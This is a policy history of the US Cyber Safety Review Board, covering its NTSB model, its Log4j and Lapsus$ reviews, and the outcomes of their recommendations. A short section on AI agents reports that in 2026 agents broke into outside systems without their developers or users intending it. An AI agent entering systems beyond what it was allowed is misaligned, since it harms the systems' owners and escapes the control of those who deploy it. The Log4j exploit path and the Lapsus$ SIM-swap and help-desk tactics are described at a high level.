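# The Cyber Safety Review Board and how to investigate incidents caused by AI agents

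## How the Cyber Safety Review Board was set up, 2021 to February 2022

The Cyber Safety Review Board (the Board) was a United States government body of officials and industry experts. It studied major cyber incidents, such as break-ins to government email or flaws in widely used software, and recommended ways to prevent similar ones. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in May 2021. It started work in February 2022 and finished three reviews before the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which it was part of, dismissed its members in January 2025.

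The board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), a White House fact sheet on the order, cites the recent SolarWinds espionage campaign, Microsoft Exchange break-ins and Colonial Pipeline attack. Officials wanted the board because, they said, organizations too often failed to learn from such incidents and repeated old mistakes.

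### How the NTSB investigates

The NTSB conducts no-fault investigations, which seek causes and ways to prevent a repeat without assigning blame or legal liability. Its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describe an investigation as a fact-finding proceeding "with no adverse parties" whose purpose does not include determining anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Investigators identify one or more probable causes and usually make safety recommendations. The reason for not assigning blame is that a mechanic or an engine maker will be more forthcoming with investigators who are not building a case against them.

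When an airliner crashes, its operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and all related records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. The agency sends a team of its own specialists in fields such as engines, weather and human performance, led by an investigator-in-charge who is a senior career employee. The airline, the manufacturer and the unions generally join as "parties". According to the NTSB's *Media Relations Following a Major Transportation Accident or Incident* (2024), they supply technical expertise that the agency may lack, but only while investigators are gathering facts. The NTSB alone analyzes those facts and determines the cause, and its five members vote on a report that the staff drafted. Parties may not send lawyers as their representatives or release investigative information to the press, and the agency can expel a party that withholds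 information.

The NTSB therefore normally works through cooperation, but it does not depend on it. It can issue subpoenas, which are orders to hand over documents or testify, and a federal court will enforce them. Its investigators can enter the accident site, take wreckage, copy records and question anyone with relevant knowledge. The agency alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence, so a manufacturer cannot remove a failed part and examine it first.

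The NTSB cannot order anyone to change anything. Under the U.S. Code, the secretary of transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing and must adopt it, adopt part of it or refuse and give reasons. The NTSB publishes the exchange in a free online database. Officials do refuse recommendations or fail to act on them. At a January 2024 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), Senator Richard Blumenthal called the NTSB's recommendations excellent and complained that many of them go unimplemented.

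The agency's standing rests largely on its independence. It sits outside the Department of Transportation and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose own decisions may have contributed to a crash. The U.S. Code's *General organization* section provides for five members, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to one political party. In 2013 the agency had about 400 full-time staff and a budget of $100 million, according to Security Boulevard's *The Establishment of a Cyber Safety Review Board* (2021). Fixed terms offer members limited protection, though. The Trump administration removed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in 2025, and he sued. In March 2026 it removed a second member, J. Todd Inman, who said he had received no reason, according to AIN's *Another NTSB Board Member Prematurely Dismissed* (2026).

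### Executive Order 14028

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity*, on May 12, 2021. Most of it deals with the security of federal networks and of the software that agencies buy. Section 5 instructed the secretary of homeland security, in consultation with the attorney general, to establish the Board. The Board was to review significant cyber incidents in civilian federal systems or outside the federal government, and to assess the threat, the vulnerabilities, repair efforts and government agencies' responses.

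The order took its definition of "significant" from an Obama-era directive, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41. The directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that puts computers, networks or their data at risk of being read by outsiders, tampered with or made unavailable, or is about to do so. A vulnerability that somebody could exploit can also count. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to US national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public confidence, civil liberties or health and safety of Americans. Neither definition requires a human attacker or a hostile motive, and the directive's preamble lists malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity as risks to networks.

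The Board could not pick its own cases. Under the order, the secretary of homeland security had to convene it whenever the government formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team that coordinates the federal response to a serious incident. Otherwise, a review began when the president directed one or the secretary thought one necessary. In October 2021 the secretary delegated this power to the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. By contrast, Congress has charged the NTSB with investigating every civil aviation accident in the country, so the NTSB does not need a cabinet secretary to send it a case.

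CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), an FAQ, lists several factors for an official to consider when deciding whether to order a review, starting with the incident's severity. Others include whether the incident exposed weaknesses well beyond its immediate victims, whether a review is likely to improve security in practice, and whether others have already analyzed the incident at length in public. The list ends with "any other factor" that would make a review in the public and national interest, so the official has almost complete discretion.

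The Board relied on companies and agencies to cooperate voluntarily because it had no subpoena power, which DHS later asked Congress to grant. It could only make recommendations, which went to the secretary of homeland security, who passed them to the president. Nothing in the order obliged a company to respond to them. Part of the difficulty is that cybersecurity has no equivalent of the FAA. Trey Herr, who directed the Cyber Statecraft Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that a report on an aviation failure has one obvious first reader, whereas the Board might need action from a wide range of agencies and private firms.

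The order also left much of the Board's design unfinished. After its first review, the Board was to propose its own mission, the thresholds for taking a case, the rules for choosing private-sector members, the sources of information it should have, and a way to get the people and companies under review to cooperate. The Board would lapse unless the secretary renewed it every two years.

### The charter and the launch

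Accounts of the Board's founding differ by as much as nine months, depending on which event they count. President Biden ordered its creation in May 2021. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) chartered it on September 21, 2021, but did not announce it publicly until February 3, 2022, when it named the members and published its *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022). The order gave the Board 90 days from its establishment to complete its first recommendations. Counting from the charter, the deadline was December 20, 2021, before DHS had publicly named the members. Some of the Board's own supporters criticized DHS for the delay, according to PBS's *Homeland Security creates new cyber safety board to review hacks*. By the February announcement, DHS and the White House had also changed the Board's first assignment from the SolarWinds campaign, which the order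 had specified, to a flaw in the Log4j software.

According to the notice, the charter allowed up to 20 members, whom the CISA director would appoint in coordination with the DHS under secretary for policy. The under secretary would also be the first chair. The Board would publish its advice "whenever possible", with redactions where the law or sensitive information required them. Because members would handle classified and confidential business material, DHS exempted the Board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires federal advisory groups to hold open meetings and keep public records.

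DHS appointed 15 members at the launch, listed in SecureWorld (2022). Eight were federal officials. Robert Silvers, the DHS under secretary, chaired the board, and the others came from the Department of Justice, the Department of Defense, the FBI, the National Security Agency, CISA, the White House budget office and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The seven members from outside government included Heather Adkins of Google, who was deputy chair; Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike; and employees of Microsoft, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks.

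All the members kept their other jobs. Those from outside government became "special government employees", a status for temporary or part-time federal service that brought them under federal ethics rules. They served in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their companies. Members had to recuse themselves from any case that involved their own interests. The Board borrowed its staff from CISA.

SC Magazine's *DHS establishes review board for cyber incidents affecting the federal government* noted at the launch that Congress had empowered the NTSB as an independent agency, while the new Board was purely advisory. Tarah Wheeler, the head of a cybersecurity company and a student pilot, told the Senate in 2024 that if the NTSB worked like the Board, the FAA administrator, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta Airlines' chief revenue officer would investigate a crash. She argued that people with full-time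 jobs elsewhere lack the time, freedom and authority for a thorough investigation, though she did not question the members' abilities.

### Are cyberattacks like plane crashes?

Some people doubted from the start that the NTSB's methods would work for cyber incidents. One was Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, who discussed the plan at the Black Hat security conference in August 2021. SC Magazine reported that he was worried about intent. Almost every accident the NTSB handles comes from inadvertent error, and everyone involved can work together because nobody wants a plane to crash. "Can we say that in cyber?" he asked. After an attack, the government has to find the perpetrator as well as fix the defenses. These two jobs conflict because safety investigators earn public trust by being open, while criminal investigators usually need secrecy. Hart knew of no agency that did both. The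 NTSB's own rules give his view some support. Its investigations normally take priority over those of other federal agencies, but there is an exception for suspected crimes.

Scott Shackelford, who chaired Indiana University's cybersecurity program and spoke alongside Hart, added that a cyberattack is much easier to hide than an airline disaster, so victims may be reluctant to come forward. Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, said in the R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* that the timelines alone would make a cyber version of the NTSB "almost impossible". She said the government would do better to sort out who does what when an incident happens.

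The usual reply was that air-crash investigation also took a long time to get right. Security Boulevard's article from the month of the order likened the Board to "the 1927 version of the NTSB" and predicted several more attempts. Herr made the same case to the Senate in 2024. The first federal body for investigating air accidents dates from the 1920s, and the NTSB reached its present form only in the 1970s, after some fifty years of fights over membership, size and independence. Wheeler mentioned one event that helped bring about these changes, a 1935 airliner crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting. According to Federal News Network's *Establishing a cyber safety review board*, the NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, and Congress made it fully independent in 1974.

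This is a fair answer to complaints about part-time members or missing powers, which Congress could fix. It does little to answer Hart's objection, because an attack is not an accident, however much the Board grows. Herr answered that objection better. He thought the Board should study the system that failed and why its builders had not anticipated the failure, and leave the study of particular attackers to others. Investigators can do this without first catching the attacker.

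### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. An AI agent incident is an event in which an AI agent causes harm or enters systems without permission. If an agent enters a company's network without permission, that is already a cyber incident under the 2016 directive, whatever the people who started the agent intended.

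Herr raised the possibility of using the Board for AI in his 2024 testimony. He told the senators that the country was building systems of perhaps unprecedented complexity, that some would fail in "complex and catastrophic ways", and that he hoped the Board would be there to explain why. In 2026, AI agents broke into real outside systems, and members of Congress proposed new review boards.

These incidents can resemble plane crashes more than ordinary hacking does, because an agent can break in when neither its developer nor its user wanted it to. Investigators may then have a failure to explain but no culprit to find. If a criminal points an agent at a victim, Hart's objection applies in full. The comparison with plane crashes also raises the question of who should investigate. Wheeler testified less than two weeks after a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight, and she told the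 senators she would not want Boeing alone to write the official history of the accident. After the break-ins of 2026, the companies that had built the agents did most of the investigating themselves.

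## The first review: the Log4j vulnerability, February to July 2022

The Board's first case was a flaw in Log4j, free software that programs written in Java use to keep a log of what they do. An online shop's server, for example, might log each customer sign-in and failed payment so that engineers can later trace a fault. Volunteers maintain Log4j under the Apache Software Foundation (Apache), a nonprofit corporation. The software is open source, so anyone can read the code and build it into their own products. According to the Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), developers had built it into thousands of other software packages.

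### How the flaw worked

In July 2013 a member of the open source community asked the Log4j team for a new feature and supplied the code. The team reviewed and accepted the code, which reached ordinary users with version 2.0 in 2014. Log4j can replace marked expressions in a line of text with values it looks up elsewhere. The new feature let Log4j do those lookups through the Java Naming and Directory Interface (JNDI), a standard way for Java programs to fetch data and objects, including from other computers.

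Log4j did not check where an expression had come from. An attacker could type an expression containing the address of a server they controlled into any field that the program logged, such as the username on a sign-in page. When Log4j processed the text, it contacted the server, and the victim's machine loaded and ran whatever code came back. The attacker needed no password, and nobody at the victim organization had to click on anything. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

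The permanent fix was to install a new version of Log4j, but organizations first had to find their old copies. Developers had put Log4j inside components, other developers had put those components inside products, and companies had bought the products without a list of what they contained. Common scanning tools struggled to find copies nested this way. Apache could not warn its users directly because, like most open source projects, it did not know who they were. Many organizations had to wait for their vendors to tell them whether they were exposed, and often the vendors did not. *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes a tracking list of 2,100 software vendors. About a third had fixed the flaw, and for more than half it was unclear whether they had fixed it or were affected at all.

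The Board spoke to groups representing organizations that already used software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a piece of software and so should have helped them find vulnerable copies of Log4j. None reported having found one that way. The lists came in inconsistent formats and often left out version numbers.

### From a private email to a public rush

On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw and a working demonstration. On November 29, Apache's volunteers started reviewing a fix in public, as open source projects usually do. They added the fix to the public code on December 5 and labeled a trial version the next day, but did not yet issue a security warning.

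The Alibaba engineer wrote again on December 9 to say that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service. BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, had posted a partly obscured screenshot of a working attack. Reports of real attacks then appeared on Twitter, and Apache brought forward the release of its official fix, version 2.15.0, to December 10.

BoundaryX's post analyzed Apache's trial version, so the Board thought it reasonable to suppose that somebody had found the flaw by working backward from the fix. The Board could not confirm this because BoundaryX did not answer its questions. Dmitri Alperovitch, a Board member, also thought it likely that the leak came from Apache's own public records, according to Uren (2022) in the security newsletter *Srsly Risky Biz*. If so, the volunteers had revealed the flaw to anyone following those records several days before they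 warned their users. The Board later advised projects to treat any publicly visible fix as disclosure and to publish the warning at the same time.

One technology company saw a spike in scanning for vulnerable machines less than two hours after the disclosure. Five days later Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, was seeing 400 attempted attacks per second. Researchers examining Log4j more closely reported four more flaws before the end of December, and Apache issued three further upgrades, so teams that had just finished patching had to start again. On December 17 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the original flaw within two weeks.

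### How the Board investigated

The board first met on February 25, 2022, eleven weeks after the flaw became public. Its members studied how people had written, distributed and repaired the software, mostly by asking those involved, since there was no wreckage or failed part to examine.

The Board sent written requests for information to 60 organizations and met representatives of nearly 40. Some organizations did both, and the Board put the total at nearly 80 organizations and individuals. These included all 15 cabinet departments, large technology and security companies, Boeing, Amtrak and the British and Israeli cyber agencies. Subcommittees pursued particular lines of inquiry, and the staff held some of the interviews themselves. US intelligence agencies reviewed the Board's account of the timeline, the attacks and their impact, and reported that their own analysis did not contradict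 it. Four days before the date on the report, an attaché from the Chinese embassy delivered a spoken statement and declined to answer follow-up questions.

The order's 90-day limit ran out in late May, even if counted from the first meeting. The Board said in a paper on its first proceedings (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022) that it had needed nearly 136 days, which matches the time between the first meeting and July 11, the date on its report. DHS released the report on July 14. The Board suggested aiming for 120 days in future, with freedom to take longer.

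The Board's charter called for five full-time CISA employees, but in October 2022 the Board was still asking CISA to assign them. Members with senior jobs elsewhere had done the missing staff's work in their own time. They also ran out of time to hear from some industries, including makers of medical devices and home networking equipment, and acknowledged that these industries might have had a different experience from those they did hear from.

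### What the Board found

The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability". It predicted that unpatched copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer, because many were unnoticed inside other products and organizations could accidentally reinstall old ones.

The Board found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts expected. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and found no sign that anyone had used the flaw maliciously before December 9. One company had seen activity over two days starting December 1, but thought it was consistent with someone testing the Alibaba engineer's demonstration.

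The Board admitted that the evidence for low exploitation was thin. Many organizations did not record whether attackers had come in through Log4j. Those that did generally had no duty to report it, and nobody collected reports centrally. Researchers were also scanning the internet for vulnerable machines, and many defenders could not tell them apart from attackers. Some attacks did succeed. One security company investigated several ransomware cases that began with Log4j in early 2022, and others saw state-backed hackers using it. Still, the Board had access to classified information and to the firms that companies call after a break-in, so a catastrophe would have been hard to hide. It is reasonable to conclude that there was no disaster, but nobody could say how many smaller break-ins there had been.

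One cabinet department spent 33,000 staff hours, about what 16 people work in a year, protecting its own networks against the Log4j vulnerability. Responding to it took people away from other work, including fixing other flaws, and the Board heard of widespread burnout. The organizations that coped best already knew what software they were running and had practiced installing updates quickly.

The Board thought a reviewer who understood the security risks of JNDI could have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers running the project had no such person available. Apache's developers told the Board that automated testing would have missed the flaw, but a thorough audit of the code might have found it. The Board did not blame the developers. It found that Apache had clear procedures for accepting new code, that the Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw responsibly and that governments had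 issued useful guidance quickly. The flaw still led to one of the largest emergencies the industry had seen, even though most people had done roughly what they were supposed to do.

The Board was more critical of China's disclosure rules. These require companies to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about flaws in their products within two days of discovery, which could give the government time to exploit them before anyone has a fix. The government apparently gained no such advantage here, because Alibaba told the ministry on December 13, when the flaw was already public and 17 days after the apparent deadline. The media reported that the ministry had punished Alibaba for the delay, but the Board could not verify this. Katie Moussouris, a Board member who runs the security company Luta Security, worried that the US government might copy the Chinese rule. In Luta Security's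 *First Report from the Cyber Safety Review Board*, she argued that only those who have to write the fix should know about a flaw before the fix is ready, because a government store of unrepaired flaws would be an obvious target for thieves.

### The 19 recommendations and what became of them

The Board made 19 recommendations in four groups. It is hard to tell how many were followed, because President Biden's order created nothing like the NTSB's system of written replies and published correspondence. *Cybersecurity* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, examined whether agencies had carried out the order, but not whether anyone had acted on the Board's recommendations.

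The first group of recommendations dealt with the continuing danger from Log4j. The Board said that organizations should keep looking for old copies and report attacks, that CISA should become a better source of authoritative advice, and that regulators should use their powers to get companies to follow that advice. It had in mind a January 2022 warning from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against Log4j. Anecdotal reports suggested that this threat prompted a good deal of patching.

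In this group of recommendations, the Board also complained that voluntary reporting had left it short of data, and it urged CISA to implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress had passed in March 2022, as fast as possible. The act requires operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA has issued a final rule. The expected date for that rule slipped from October 2025 to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025), and then to September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10, 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026),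 so mandatory reporting had not begun more than four years after the Board's review.

In the second group the Board asked organizations to adopt practices that security experts already recommended: keeping an accurate inventory of their software, having written plans for handling flaws, and following recognized methods for writing secure code. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to require secure development practices from their software suppliers, and in March 2024 it and CISA issued a form on which suppliers could attest to them. The Board can claim little credit for this requirement, since GAO traced it to the 2021 order. In January 2026 *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), issued by the budget office's new director, canceled the policy as "unproven and burdensome". Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of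 their software and hardware, but each can now decide whether to use the form.

The third group of recommendations concerned the people who write software, especially unpaid ones. The Board wanted security training in every computer science degree and better SBOMs. It also wanted companies and agencies to give money and staff time to the open source projects they rely on, and it wanted a trial program to maintain the most widely used packages. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that technology companies had already pledged $150 million over two years for open source security. Eight days after the report came out, Google published its plans for acting on the recommendations in a post by two of its executives, Hansen and Venables (2022). Google employed the Board's deputy chair, so its support is weak evidence of how companies with no seat on the Board responded.

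The last group were mostly ideas to investigate. The Board wanted the government to explore requiring SBOMs from its suppliers, research what would motivate companies to write safer software, and consider a central inventory of all the software federal agencies use. A working group would spend up to three years studying whether software could detect and report its own known flaws. Under Vought's policy, agencies may ask suppliers for an SBOM but are not required to.

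Another of these ideas came from aviation. NASA runs a voluntary, confidential system for pilots and others to report safety problems, including near misses. The Board asked for a six-month study of a cyber equivalent, where people could report dangerous flaws anonymously and without punishment. The Board recognized that a collection of unrepaired flaws would be dangerous if it leaked, which was also Moussouris's objection to the Chinese rule, and that a voluntary system can only collect what people choose to send.

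### How good was the report?

Early reactions were mostly favorable. Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast* welcomed an authoritative account of the incident and said the Board had done what supporters of such a body had hoped. Uren thought the work on the timeline was terrific, especially the debunking of claims that attackers had used the flaw before its disclosure. A central body with access to many companies was well placed to do this because each firm had seen only a small part of the event.

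Uren was less impressed by how broad the recommendations were. The NTSB can identify a faulty part by number, whereas the Board was asking universities to teach secure programming, which might take years to make any difference. Uren accepted that software is not an airplane and that the broad recommendations did address root causes, the underlying failures without which the incident would not have happened. But the Board also addressed seven of its 19 recommendations, going by their headings, to "organizations" or software developers in general, so nobody in particular has to explain why if they are not followed.

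Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer who spent more than a decade as a main developer of the FreeBSD operating system, criticized the report in *CSRB's Opus One*, which appeared in ACM Queue and then in Communications of the ACM. He called the report the first he knew of from a dedicated accident board for IT security, but complained that the Board had not examined the design decision behind the flaw. Log4j's developers had deliberately added a feature that could fetch objects from elsewhere. It worked as they intended, but using it on text from strangers was dangerous.

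Kamp pointed to the Board's appendix of warnings from security researchers. Speakers at a major security conference had shown in 2016 how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups, and others published related work in 2015, 2017 and 2019. The Board did not ask why none of these warnings had led anyone to reconsider the feature, or at least to warn users in the documentation. Kamp did not think the developers had been foolish in 2013, because people who write free software rarely know where their code will end up. By his estimate, a password scrambler he wrote as a stopgap in 1994 was protecting half the passwords on the internet two years later. He wanted projects to write down the assumptions behind their designs and check from time to time whether they still held.

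This criticism is fair. The Board did consider the flaw's origin, asking whether a better review in 2013 would have caught it. But an air-crash investigator who found four published warnings about a part would want to know who had read them and what they did next. Asking this might have produced the kind of specific recommendation that Uren found lacking.

Two of Kamp's claims are less well supported. He wrote that Chinese law forbids companies from telling anyone but the ministry about a flaw without permission, but the Board read the rules as allowing companies to tell whoever has to fix it. He also supposed that ignoring the Board's official recommendations could be bad for an official's career, but Vought's memo suggests otherwise.

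### An "easy" case

The Board was pleasantly surprised by how many companies helped, though some declined. Its chair and deputy chair, Robert Silvers and Heather Adkins, thought industry had come to understand that the Board was not a regulator and was not looking for someone to blame.

By October 2022 the Board had a more cautious explanation, describing Log4j as an "easy" case for cooperation. The flaw was in free software written by volunteers and had affected thousands of organizations at once. No single company was accused, and few of the affected organizations were under investigation for their part in it. A security firm that described what it had seen was discussing someone else's mistake and might get some credit for helping.

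The Board expected more difficulty with an incident at a single organization, which might have good reasons to withhold what it knew. Most AI agent incidents would fall into this harder category, since the agent's developer often holds the best records of what the agent did.

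## The second review: the Lapsus$ hacking group, December 2022 to August 2023

In December 2022 DHS announced that the Board would next study Lapsus$, a loosely organized group of hackers who broke into large companies and government agencies and tried to extort money from them. The group operated openly, with a public Telegram channel where it announced its attacks to tens of thousands of followers, advertised for company employees willing to sell access, and held polls on whom to attack next.

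Lapsus$ had eight to ten known members in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). Several were teenagers. The group became widely known in December 2021 with an attack on Brazil's health ministry, CyberScoop reported. The attackers deleted the country's database of COVID-19 vaccinations. Later victims included Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and Okta, which manages sign-ins for other businesses, according to Insurance Journal's *Lapsus$ Hacking Group Will Be Focus of DHS Cyber Review Board* (2022). The Record also lists Uber.

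It was unclear what the hackers wanted. They threatened to publish Nvidia's confidential data unless the company removed a limit on using its products to mine cryptocurrency. The FBI told the Board it had found no evidence that anyone paid Lapsus$ a ransom, but a security company said some victims had. The group claimed to care only about money, but researchers suspected that its members also wanted fame and amusement and, in Brazil, had political motives.

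### How the hackers got in

Researchers did not see the hackers use any previously unknown software flaws. Mostly they tricked people, paid them or impersonated them.

Many companies ask employees for a second proof of identity after the password, often a code sent by text message. Lapsus$ took over phone numbers to get these codes. When a customer buys a new phone, the phone company can move the customer's number to a new SIM card, the chip that identifies a phone to the network. In a fraudulent SIM swap, an attacker gets the number moved to their own card and receives the victim's calls and texts. Lapsus$ hijacked the accounts of phone company employees and contractors to make these swaps, and offered insiders as much as $20,000 a week to make them for the group. One researcher told the Board that some store employees had accepted as little as $500 to $1,000. The hackers also tried to take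 over phone accounts belonging to FBI and Defense Department personnel, but extra protections on those accounts stopped them.

Some employees let the hackers in by mistake. A caller would pose as a colleague, answer the security questions with personal details gathered beforehand, and persuade the support desk to reset a password. The hackers also sent employees repeated sign-in requests, sometimes late at night, until somebody approved one.

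Hackers also got in through contractors. Large companies often hire outsourcing firms to run customer support or enter data, and give those firms' staff access to company systems. In January 2022, hackers took over the computer of a support contractor at one such firm and used it to reach the internal tools of the firm's client. They were targeting the client's customers. The Board did not name the client in its text, but its source was Okta's account of being hacked.

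Some members of Lapsus$ also forged emergency requests from the authorities for users' data. US law lets online services grant such requests immediately if someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The hackers used the data to extort people or take over their phone numbers. Researchers were tracking at least 112 internet domains that attackers had used to send forged requests, including some that belonged to real police forces.

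Once inside a company, the hackers sometimes listened in as its staff planned their response. In one case, they took over a shared screen and deleted material while the victims watched.

### How the Board investigated

Lapsus$ shared members and methods with other groups, and researchers often disagreed about who had carried out an attack. The Board therefore included several related groups in its review, such as Yanluowang, which used ransomware, and 0ktapus, which stole source code and information about cryptocurrency accounts. It looked for the methods these groups had in common and the defenses that had worked against them, and did not try to settle who was responsible for each attack.

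The Board heard from nearly 40 organizations and individuals, about half as many as for Log4j. It approached 12 organizations that the hackers had targeted. Six took part, four declined and two did not reply. The Board also consulted 28 organizations for their expertise, including the FBI, Britain's National Crime Agency, Verizon, several security firms and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies. It used about 130 public sources as well, because the hackers had done so much publicly.

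The Board thought it had enough information for a meaningful review, but it saw fear of legal liability as one reason victims were unwilling to talk. It promised anonymity to the targeted organizations that took part. Companies that had coped well probably had less to lose by talking, so the Board may have heard too little from those that had done badly. That possibility weakens its finding that organizations with practiced response plans and several layers of defense recovered best, though the finding is plausible.

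The report is dated July 24, 2023, nearly eight months after the announcement, which is almost twice the Board's suggested target of 120 days. DHS released it on August 10, according to Intelligence Community News' *CSRB releases report on Lapsus$ activities*.

### What the Board found

The Board's main finding was that login codes sent by text message or phone call no longer protect most organizations and consumers well enough. Hardware-based methods, such as physical security keys, gave the best protection because there is no code for an attacker to intercept. The Board acknowledged in a footnote that security specialists already widely recognized the problem. Many organizations had kept the weaker methods because the stronger ones were awkward to use or did not fit the way people worked.

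Phone companies had a similar difficulty. They have to help customers who have lost their identity documents, are traveling abroad or are escaping domestic abuse, so they cannot demand more proof of identity from everyone. Their stores also rely on low-paid, barely vetted employees. Attackers had bribed some of these employees and stolen store devices that could change a customer's phone service.

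Some companies had left outsourcing firms out of their security planning, even though those firms could reach sensitive systems. Most contracts did not clearly assign responsibility for preventing or responding to break-ins. After the attacks, some companies brought the work back in-house. Those that kept outsourcing found it hard to check whether security had improved.

The Board also doubted that the penalties for minors were enough to deter them. In March 2022 police in London announced seven arrests, and within days Lapsus$ declared that it was "back from vacation" and posted more stolen data. However, the FBI saw no activity from the group after September 2022 and thought the arrests were the likely reason. According to Lanterman (2023), a court later found that an 18-year-old from Oxford was a member of the group and had leaked clips of an unreleased game while violating his bail conditions.

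One member had been posting about breaking into networks at the age of 11 or 12. Britain and the Netherlands run programs that steer young hackers toward legal work, but the Board found nothing comparable in the United States.

### The recommendations and what followed

The Board made ten recommendations. It urged technology companies to begin moving away from text-message codes immediately and to offer ways of signing in without a password. It said phone companies should let customers lock their numbers against SIM swaps, and should wait up to 24 hours before making a swap for someone who could not prove their identity. It also wanted the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission to enforce good practice, penalize lax security and require phone companies to report how many fraudulent swaps occurred.

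The Board recommended that companies write security requirements into their contracts with outsourcing firms, and that online services consider using digital signatures to verify emergency data requests. It also asked Congress to explore funding for programs that keep young people out of cybercrime. Much of this advice was more specific than the advice on Log4j, and more of it named an agency that could act.

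The clearest response came from the FCC, which in November 2023 adopted rules requiring wireless companies to verify customers securely before moving their numbers and to notify them immediately of any such request. The FCC's chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, cited the Board's recommendation, according to the Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024). However, the FCC had taken part in the Board's review and had announced the proposed rules on July 11, a month before the report came out, so the Board probably strengthened the case for the rules but did not originate them.

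The rules were also slow to take effect. The FCC (2023) published them in December but delayed several sections indefinitely. It later postponed compliance with all the rules until the White House budget office gave its approval, which was not expected before late November 2024, according to TLP's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). Even on that schedule, phone companies would not have to comply until at least 15 months after the report's release.

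The Board's list of its achievements also includes guidance from CISA and the National Security Agency on obstacles to secure sign-in, and a White House proposal to make federal contractors report incidents quickly. Both came out within two months of the report, but that does not prove the report caused them. CISA, the National Security Agency and the White House all had officials on the Board.

In September 2023, a month after the report was published, attackers used similar techniques against the casino companies Caesars and MGM. The Board took this as further evidence that its report was timely. Most companies had not had enough time to change their practices, so the attacks do not show whether the advice worked.

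### Was Lapsus$ the right case?

CISA's director, Jen Easterly, who commissioned the review, cited the range of victims and the variety of tactics as reasons to study Lapsus$, according to FCW's *Cyber Safety Review Board to focus its next report on the Lapsus$* (2022). Robert Silvers, the Board's chair, told reporters that the review would benefit defenders across the country.

John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 large technology companies, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs in January 2024 that Log4j had been an obvious choice for review but that his members had more questions about Lapsus$. He said the report had strayed into other groups' attacks and seemed to repeat a lot of existing advice. He wanted the government to work with industry on criteria for choosing cases and to publish them. His members, which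 included Google, Amazon and Microsoft, had an interest in making the choice predictable, because the Board was by then reviewing a break-in at Microsoft.

Tarah Wheeler told the senators more bluntly that the first two reviews had led to recommendations to "patch stuff and use better multifactor authentication", which everyone in her field already knew. She joked that if the Board had investigated a plane crash, it might have found that the pilot flew into the ground and advised against doing it again. She wanted the Board to explain where each process had failed.

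Trey Herr objected to the review's subject because he wanted the Board to study specific, complex failures and leave particular attackers to others. He said other bodies could also study broad trends, in some ways more effectively. He suggested that the Board might go back to old incidents that mattered more than people realized at the time.

There is still a good case for studying many victims together. A company cannot protect its staff's phone numbers from a phone company employee who hands them over, and it may not know that others were attacked in the same way. By comparing attacks, the Board could see that phone companies were a common weakness and address its advice to them and their regulators. Advice can be worth repeating to a regulator that has the power to enforce it, even if the advice is familiar.

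A broad review is also less vulnerable to refusals. Half of the targeted organizations that the Board approached did not take part, but the Board could still finish its review. If it had focused on a single company and that company had refused, it might have had very little to report.

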